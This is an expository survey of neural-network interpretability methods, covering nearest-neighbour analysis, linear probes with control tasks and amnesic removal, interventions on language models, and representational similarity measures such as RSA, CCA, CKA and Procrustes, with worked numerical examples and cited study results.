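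A nearest-neighbour search can still find inputs that share a feature when that feature accounts for only a small share of the variance, because the search picks the closest inputs rather than random ones. Suppose a difference in an easy feature adds 10 to the squared distance, a difference in the hard feature adds 1, and nothing else varies. Among 1,000 random inputs, about 250 match a given input on both features, so its ten nearest neighbours all share its hard feature.

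With ten independent easy features, only about one other input in the search set matches on all ten, and about ten more differ in just one. Almost all of the ten nearest neighbours come from these inputs, and only about half of them share the hard feature, which is no better than chance. This happens because the easy features affect distance more than the hard one does, and too few inputs match on all of them.

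Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. When the network had learned only one easy feature, the hard feature was easier to see with t-SNE than in a plot of the top two directions of variance. It became difficult to find as the number of easy features grew. Keeping only the top two directions of variance preserved the easy feature perfectly but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

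Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances in one network with those in another. By this measure, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy feature, and very different from those trained on only the hard one.

Networks trained on several hard features scored as less similar to one another than to networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs. Two networks could therefore get a high similarity score while sharing only their easiest features, or a low one while computing the same hard features in different ways. Cosine distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance.

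### Why some features take up more variance

One cause is the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For instance, it can test whether exactly one of two bits is 1 by checking for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate results, which also account for some of the variance.

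The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues both trained the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant bits. The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the layer helped compute the hard feature, but it correctly describes how much the answer itself affects distances.

They also found that features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than features present in half of them. Rarity alone accounts for some of this difference. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, and the average vectors for inputs with and without it differ by Δ, it explains a variance of p(1 − p)‖Δ‖². That is 0.25‖Δ‖² for a common feature and 0.09‖Δ‖² for a rare one, so the rare feature would explain 64% less variance even if the network separated both equally well.

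The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. When residual networks (ResNets) learned to classify the colour, texture and shape of single objects, shape accounted for the most variance, even though the networks learned colour first.

Variance is a poor guide to importance in some language models too. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Removing all variation along them did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Shifting activations along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output less than shifting them equally far in random directions.

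The removal test is the stronger evidence because an equal shift is small compared with the natural variation along those eight directions. The pattern also depends on the model and layer. Variance was spread widely in every tested layer of Pythia-70m but concentrated in the middle layer of the Qwen models.

The share of variance a feature explains can also change with depth. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) compared the same programs written in several programming languages. In the middle layers, a program's behavior explained more of the variance than its language did, while in earlier and later layers the language explained more. A search for programs that do the same thing would therefore probably work best in the middle layers.

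### Computing on encrypted information

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show how far a system's computation can differ from the visible arrangement of its representations.

A toy version can add single digits. Adding the secret random keys 8 and 5 to 3 and 4, and keeping only the last digit of each result, encrypts them as 1 and 9. The sum of the encrypted digits ends in 0, and the sum of the keys ends in 3. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the correct answer, 7. Full schemes can carry out any calculation in this way.

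If the keys are new each time, distances between the encrypted digits contain no information about the original digits, and a probe without the keys would do no better than chance. Yet the system adds correctly every time. A system may therefore use a property even when a probe fails to find it.

The example shows what is possible, not what trained networks usually do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may bias neural networks toward simpler representations.

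### A probe is also a choice of distance

A linear probe for one property gives each input the score w · h + b. The squared difference between the scores of two inputs is

(w · (h − h′))² = (h − h′)ᵀ wwᵀ (h − h′)

This is a squared distance measured only along the probe's direction. Replacing wwᵀ with the identity matrix gives ordinary squared Euclidean distance, and replacing it with Σ⁻¹ gives squared distance after whitening. The three distances differ only in how they weight the layer's directions.

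The first example used three points, A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1). By Euclidean distance, A's nearest neighbour is C. A probe that reads only the second coordinate puts A and B at distance zero, so B becomes A's nearest neighbour.

Goodman said that a bare claim of similarity is missing the respect in which two things are similar. The labels used to train a probe supply that respect, which helps when the question is already known. A search by ordinary distance needs no labels and may find a similarity nobody thought to look for.

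The direction that matters for a comparison may account for very little of the ordinary distance between inputs. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to scores for states of mind in each of five representation spaces. These directions carried between 1.6% and 4.8% of the total variance, more than any of 500 random directions in the same space, but at least 95% of the average squared distance came from differences along other directions.

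### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough capacity can compute a property that the layer doesn't represent in any convenient form. If a layer identifies each word, for example, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ran" a verb. High accuracy would then show only that the layer distinguishes words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for memorisation by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

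The experiment used the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 45 part-of-speech labels. The table compares a linear probe with two probes that have a hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task but memorised random labels far better. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably make probes more selective.

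Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that a layer actually encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this use of control tasks. Its probe, which queries the language model through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random labels. This made it the least selective probe by that measure, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite.

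The objection to selectivity is that accuracy on random labels doesn't depend on the probe alone, because random labels are easier to learn from a layer that identifies words clearly. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer. It is still useful for detecting memorisation, but a low value doesn't show that the layer lacks the property.

An untrained network provides another check on probe results. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the untrained network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. A high score after training would therefore not show that training had made the feature readable.

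Controls work best when they test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would succeed when copied into another run of the model. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

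The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, a difference that position alone cannot explain. The average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### When the network doesn't use what the probe reads

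A probe can also correctly read a property that the network never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's final layer and measuring how well the model still predicted words. Their method trains a linear probe, removes the directions that probe uses, and repeats until no new probe beats guessing the most common label.

Removing directions may damage the model regardless of what they represent, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

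| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
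| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. When they hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, so BERT may use the information slightly in that setting.

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing a property. Six properties are weak evidence about probes in general, but a single clear case like phrase boundaries is enough to show that a property a probe can read may be unimportant to a later computation.

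The large drops in the table are harder to interpret. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, which would damage almost any computation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. One of them, mean projection, removes only one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest.

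| Word prediction after removing | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops aren't evidence that BERT used those properties. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a property, gave similar results. BERT appears to use all three properties, but much less than the original drops suggested.

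Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. But removing too much information is unlikely to explain the original phrase-boundary result, because it would make a property look more important, not less. BERT may have kept the information in a form that linear probes could not read.

### Interventions on current language models

If changing activations along a probe's direction has no effect, the network may not use the property, but the probe may also have picked the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in probes that predict a number by least squares. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the probe's weight on each component is

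weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. When λ is 0, a component with very little variance can get a huge weight.

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 10. With λ/n = 1, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to about 0.001.

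Emneby and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict a person's year of birth from the activations for their name. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activations into another's. If the model used that direction, the decade of birth it predicted should move toward the first person's.

The prediction was typically off by 3.7 decades with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and by 2.7 with the best penalised probe. A direction trained directly to make such swaps work did only slightly better, at 2.5. The best penalised probe's direction was 26 degrees from the trained one, while the unpenalised probe's was almost at a right angle to it.

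Testing the probes on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose sharply, but not in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. In that transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples much better than the penalised one, yet changing activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the interventions work. That is sensible, but the evidence comes from one language model and one toy model. They also evaluated the interventions on the same data they used to choose the penalty. Their theory doesn't cover classifiers, which most probes are. Even the best direction left a large error, so it captured only part of how Llama represents birth years.

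Other studies support the distinction between reading and control with varying strength. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe on Minerva-7B recognised false premises with 77% accuracy, but concludes that the probe's direction gave no control over the false answers. The results are less decisive, because intervening with that direction at the probe's best layer succeeded in 18 of 29 cases. The study's own method succeeded in 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.118).

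In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the sparse autoencoder features behind a truthfulness probe. The features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour, so inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace intervening on the model.

Several works, including *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that an intervention may change the intended property only partly, or change other properties too. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based methods that favour easy features. A successful intervention shows that one feature matters, but the network may also depend on features that nobody has tested.

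The meaning of a probe's direction can also change with context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a few turns in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers, the probes scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

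The probe might have been tracking which answer was expected rather than which was true, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data. During a role-played conversation about the model's consciousness, the new probe still worked on general questions, but its ratings reversed for questions about that subject. Steering the model along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A probe tested only on isolated questions may therefore fail in a long conversation, even if it passed every control and intervention when it was trained.

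## Measures that compare two representation spaces

A probe tests for a single property, but researchers often want a broader comparison, such as whether two networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same inputs in the same way. Representational similarity measures summarize the comparison in a single score. Each measure ignores some differences between the spaces, so the same two networks can score as similar on one measure and dissimilar on another.

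### Why coordinates do not match across networks

Subtracting one network's activations from another's, unit by unit, is not a reliable way to compare them, because units have no natural order. If a layer has ten units, one can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, without changing any output. Two networks trained from different random starts therefore need not end up with the same order. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) names this lack of correspondence as a key difficulty in analysing hidden layers. The layers may also have different numbers of units.

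A unit in one network may also correspond to a mixture of several units in the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) consider a layer whose activations form a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. If the next layer computes σ(XW + β), replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the result unchanged because XAA⁻¹W = XW.

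A measure therefore needs a rule for which changes of coordinates to ignore. The main candidates are:

- rotations, which here include reflections and reorderings of the units
- uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number
- invertible linear maps, which can also stretch some directions more than others

In the formulas below, X and Y are the tables of two spaces for the same n inputs, with the mean subtracted from each column. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

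### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008, compares distances instead of coordinates. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each space, which gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers, and then correlates the lists:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j)) over all pairs i < j

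The formula can compare two systems even if their parts are not similar. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used it to compare 180 regions in each half of the human cortex with the layers of 37 vision and language models. Early visual regions best matched the shallow layers of the vision models.

With Euclidean distance, RSA gives the same result after rotation or uniform scaling, but unequal stretching can change it. RSA cannot identify which units produce a distance, since a rotation can spread one unit's activity over many. Some researchers replace Euclidean distance with 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. With either measure, researchers may compare the two spaces by correlating the distances or their ranks.

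### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of units that agree across the two spaces. It first finds the weights a and b for which Xa and Yb have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until it has one correlation for each of the p units in the narrower layer. A common summary is

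R²_CCA = (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ²

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either space, because the weights can undo the map. It therefore scores the raw and stretched inputs of the opening example as identical.

The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects how a network learns, and that networks trained from different initial weights develop similar high-variance directions, a shared pattern that CCA discards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

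CCA also becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, if two layers of 4,096 units are compared on 1,000 images, CCA gives a perfect score even if one layer contains random numbers, because an invertible linear map can carry any 1,000 linearly independent vectors to any other 1,000. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure unaffected by invertible linear maps has this problem. Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce it. SVCCA first drops the directions with little variance, typically keeping 99% of the total variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations.

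Rescaling a single ReLU unit leaves a network's outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate, which is a reason to want a measure that ignores such rescaling. But a measure that ignores both rescaling and rotation must also ignore every other invertible linear map, because each one consists of a rotation, a separate rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products between inputs. In its linear form,

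CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Linear CKA is also the cosine between two vectors, each listing the dot products of every pair of inputs in one of the spaces. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly doesn't change linear CKA, but stretching it unequally can. For the inputs A, B and C before and after the stretching layer, linear CKA is 0.35, whereas CCA is 1.

When two spaces share the same principal directions, CKA weights each direction in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and a copy of it has unrelated noise of equal variance in place of the second coordinate. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.9999, while R²_CCA falls from 1 to 0.5. CKA is therefore barely affected by a change in a low-variance direction, even if the network's output depends on that direction.

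A version called kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a function that falls off quickly with distance makes the score depend more on inputs that are close together.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the corresponding layer of another network had the highest similarity score.

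| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result made CKA popular, but the gap between the measures depends on the type of network. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well, and R²_CCA was among the best.

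CKA has also led to findings that other methods could check. In a network that repeated each layer eight times, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last layer by CKA. Classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

### Procrustes distance and mutual nearest neighbours

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation:

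P(X, Y) = min_R ‖X − YR‖_F

Here R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and if the tables differ in width, columns of zeros are added to the narrower one. Analysts often divide each table by its norm first, so that uniform scaling doesn't affect the distance. The distance then lies between 0 and √2, and its square is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX.

In the example with variances 100 and 1, replacing the second coordinate with noise reduces s from 1 to 100/101, or 0.990. This change is small, but it is about 100 times as large as the change in CKA, because s weights each direction by its variance and CKA weights it by the variance squared.

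Mutual nearest neighbours applies the neighbourhood overlap from the study of layers to two networks. A variant uses the Jaccard similarity of the two neighbour lists. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 0.33. Both scores stay the same as long as every input keeps the same neighbours, so they don't depend on how far apart distant groups lie.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores all invertible linear maps | Cannot detect |
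|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean) | Yes | Yes | No | Which units produce the distances |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which directions dominate the distances |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Most changes in low-variance directions |
| Procrustes | Yes | If normalised | No | Which units produce the arrangement |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | Where distant groups lie relative to each other |

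### Two examples on a line

These measures can disagree even on six inputs with one coordinate in each space. With one coordinate per space, linear CKA and R²_CCA both equal the squared correlation between the two lists of positions.

In the first example, the positions are (0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103) in one space and (0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101) in the other. The two groups of three stay 100 apart, but two inputs in each group trade places. After subtracting the means, the products of matching positions add up to 15,001.3, and the squares in each list add up to 15,009.3. The correlation is therefore 0.9995 and CKA is 0.999. Yet every input has a different nearest neighbour in the second space. For example, the first input's nearest neighbour changes from the second input to the third.

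In the other example, the positions are (0, 1, 100, 101, 200, 201) and (100, 101, 0, 1, 200, 201). The inputs form three tight pairs in both spaces, but two of the pairs swap places. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, while the correlation falls to 0.50 and CKA to 0.25.

| Measure | Inputs trade places within groups | Whole pairs trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA and R²_CCA | 0.999 | 0.25 |
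| RSA, correlating distances | 0.999 | 0.42 |
| RSA, correlating ranks of distances | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised (0 is identical) | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of single nearest neighbours | 0 | 1 |

The overlap is the right score for checking whether two networks would return the same images in a search. CKA or RSA is more informative if the question is whether both networks place dogs nearer to cats than to trucks. Using ranks lowers the first RSA score because ranks give more weight to the small distances within groups.

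The measures based on long distances also depend on how a space bends. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compares a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the sheet are identical, but the two come out as very different under Procrustes and CKA, because these measures use straight lines through the surrounding space. If the roll is loose and the inputs are dense, nearest neighbours should mostly stay the same.

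An alternative measure compares how two networks stretch small changes to an input. It finds the directions in which one network stretches them most and least relative to the other, then computes 1 minus the ratio of the least relative stretch to the most. If one network doubles distances in one direction and preserves them in another, while the second network preserves both, the difference is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The final score is the average difference over inputs.

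This method distinguished networks trained in a "rich" regime, where training reshapes the hidden features, from those trained in a "lazy" regime, where the features barely change. Common measures gave the two kinds high similarity scores. But the method requires each network's response to small changes in the input, so recorded activations alone are not enough.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

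Two networks can also get a high score because both preserve distances that were in the data before either network processed it.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how serious this can be, using 20 images from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained ResNet-18. The CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the two random networks but only 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although the second pair should have had far more in common.

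Their correction removes the part of each network's similarities that the inputs predict. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between inputs and K the table for a layer. The corrected table is

dK = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

where ⟨·, ·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This is a linear regression of K on K⁰. The last step is to compare the two corrected tables with CKA or RSA as usual. (For CKA, one must first remove any negative eigenvalues.)

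For example, suppose three pairs of inputs have similarities (10, 5, 0) in the raw data, (11, 3, 0) in one network and (9, 7, 0) in another. The cosine between the two networks' lists is 0.92. α is 1 for both networks, so the corrected lists are (1, −2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), which have a cosine of −1. The networks changed the similarities in exactly opposite ways, but the first cosine is high because both lists are still close to the raw data's.

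After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 between the random networks and to 0.72 between the original and fine-tuned networks, so the fine-tuned pair now scores higher, as expected. Using only 20 images may also have raised the original scores, since *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* warns that the usual CKA estimate is too high for small samples.

Cui and colleagues then compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise or by shuffling the weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, with ordinary CKA, none of the trained pairs scored significantly higher than the noisy pairs, and 28% scored significantly higher than the shuffled ones. With corrected CKA, all of them did in both cases. From the fifth block on, no more than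 4% did with either version.

The correction also helped in a test on fine-tuning. The researchers expected a model to change less when the new data resembled the old. Across versions of a language model fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, the rank correlation between data similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. For image models, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.90. These figures are uncertain because the test covered only four languages and four image styles.

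The correction raised the rank correlation between two networks' dissimilarity and the gap in their accuracy on distorted images only from 0.139 to 0.145, so neither the original nor the corrected score was much use for predicting how a network would perform.

The correction can also remove too much. If a task requires a network to keep certain inputs apart and those inputs already differ in the raw data, two networks that both preserve the difference share a real similarity, and subtracting the input similarities removes part of the evidence for it. It therefore makes sense to report both the corrected and uncorrected scores, especially for early layers, where they are likely to differ most.

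### What the scores imply about readouts

A high score would mean more if it guaranteed that later layers, or a probe, could get the same information from both spaces. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove a link of this kind for linear readouts. Let z be a list of target values, one for each of the n inputs, such as 1 for animals and −1 for objects. They choose the weights w that maximise

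(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first part of the objective rewards agreement between the readout Xw and the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on a matrix G. The same is done for Y, and the dot product of the two readouts is averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance.

Once normalised to lie between 0 and 1, this average is exactly one of the familiar measures:

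- If G is the identity matrix, the penalty falls on large weights and the result is linear CKA. Low-variance directions count little because reading them requires large weights.
- If G is the covariance matrix of the activations, the penalty falls on the size of the readout and the result is R²_CCA. A direction's variance then makes no difference.

CKA measures how similar two readouts would be on average across targets. But these targets are unlike real tasks because they assign unrelated values to nearly identical photographs. Two spaces can also have a high average similarity yet differ completely on the one property a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst targets, as well as a score for a single fixed target. That score, or a comparison of two probes, is more useful than CKA for a question about one property.

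They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, after a normalisation that depends on G. However, two spaces can have a large Procrustes distance and still support similar linear readouts. For example, if the difference between the spaces is spread over about 50 directions, their Procrustes distance can be 1 (the maximum is 1.41) while the average squared difference between readouts is only 0.02 (the maximum is 2).

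*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) goes further and defines two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input. Under this definition, applying a reversible transformation to a representation, linear or not, does not affect its similarity to others. Kornblith and colleagues had already objected to measuring similarity by information alone. In a network whose layers are all reversible, every layer contains the same information, so the pixels and the last hidden layer would count as identical.

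### Activity unrelated to the task

Since RSA and CKA add up differences in all directions, activity that has nothing to do with a network's task can determine the score. A simple case proves it. Suppose each of two networks has one coordinate for its answer, with variance t, and one for something irrelevant, such as brightness, with variance u. Let ρ_t be the correlation between the two answers and ρ_u the correlation between the two brightness coordinates, with all other correlations zero. Then

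CKA = (t²ρ_t² + u²ρ_u²) / (t² + u²)

When the coordinates are normally distributed and there are many inputs, RSA on squared Euclidean distances has the same value. As u grows relative to t, the score approaches ρ_u² regardless of the answers.

| Case, with t = 1 and u = 9 | Score |
|---|---|
| Same brightness, unrelated answers | 0.99 |
| Same answers, unrelated brightness | 0.01 |

The networks trained on easy and hard features showed a similar effect, with the easy features in the role of brightness.

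*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found the same problem in a simulation. It kept the correlation between two systems' decision variables (the numbers on which their choices depend) fixed and added shared fluctuations that were irrelevant to the task. RSA soon levelled off as the irrelevant activity dominated. A measure that correlates only the decision variables was mostly unaffected, as expected from its design. On recordings from monkeys, however, the two measures were positively correlated, so irrelevant activity need not ruin RSA in practice.

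Low scores can also mislead. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry. Both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by architecture.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing the measures experimentally requires pairs of networks whose true similarity is known. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) introduced six tests based on such pairs and used them to evaluate 24 measures across 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. All the networks were classifiers, and most tests used the last hidden layer.

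Two of the tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. For three others, researchers create distinct groups of networks by randomising some of the training labels, planting shortcuts in the data or altering the training inputs. Networks from the same group should score as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether layers of one network are less similar the further apart they are.

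The table shows some results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on photographs. Scores for predictions and layer order are rank correlations. A score of 1 for label groups means perfect separation. "Neighbours" is the Jaccard score.

| Measure | Predictions, BERT | Predictions, ResNet18 | Label groups, BERT | Label groups, ResNet18 | Layer order, BERT | Layer order, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
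| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.81 | **1.00** | 0.11 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.96 | **0.97** |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | **0.59** | **1.00** | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Neighbours | **0.54** | **0.36** | 0.35 | **1.00** | 0.96 | 0.55 |

No measure was best for every kind of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The neighbour score, which researchers rarely use for this purpose, ranked first for images. Scores also depended on how the data was prepared. Omitting the step that scales each table to norm 1 raised the Procrustes score for BERT's label groups from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that the overall size of the activations reflected how random the labels were.

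The layer test's assumption is doubtful, because the number of layers between two spaces was a poor predictor of their similarity in ResNet152. A neighbour score of 0.55 for ResNet18 may therefore describe the network accurately. The test on predictions is harder to dismiss, and its modest correlations mean that a similarity score is a weak predictor of how often two networks will disagree.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, instead judged each measure by how well it separated families of vision models that differed in architecture or training method. They used 35 models trained on ImageNet. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, while predicting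 one model's units from another's with an unrestricted linear map scored lower.

Separating model families is useful for classifying models, but it isn't evidence that a measure detects what the models compute, because a measure sensitive to irrelevant traces of architecture would also separate the families. The recurrent networks also fell into groups by architecture, even though they solved the task in similar ways.

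### The same arrangement with different units

Two spaces can get a perfect score from RSA, CKA or Procrustes even if their individual units respond to different inputs. Suppose a layer gives images of the digit 3 the vector (1, 0) and images of the digit 7 the vector (0, 1), so each unit responds to one digit. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these vectors to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both units are then active for both digits, but every distance between images is the same as before.

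Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced this kind of difference by training. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, 20 of them ordinary and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. All 40 had an accuracy of about 98.5%. The table compares both kinds with ordinary networks. The organisation of units is a score for how similarly the units' response patterns are spread out.

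| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant, but those in the first three were not. The sets of units that the specialised networks relied on for each digit also overlapped less. This is good evidence that networks with matching arrangements can differ in internal organisation, so a high CKA may not mean that two networks use the same circuits.

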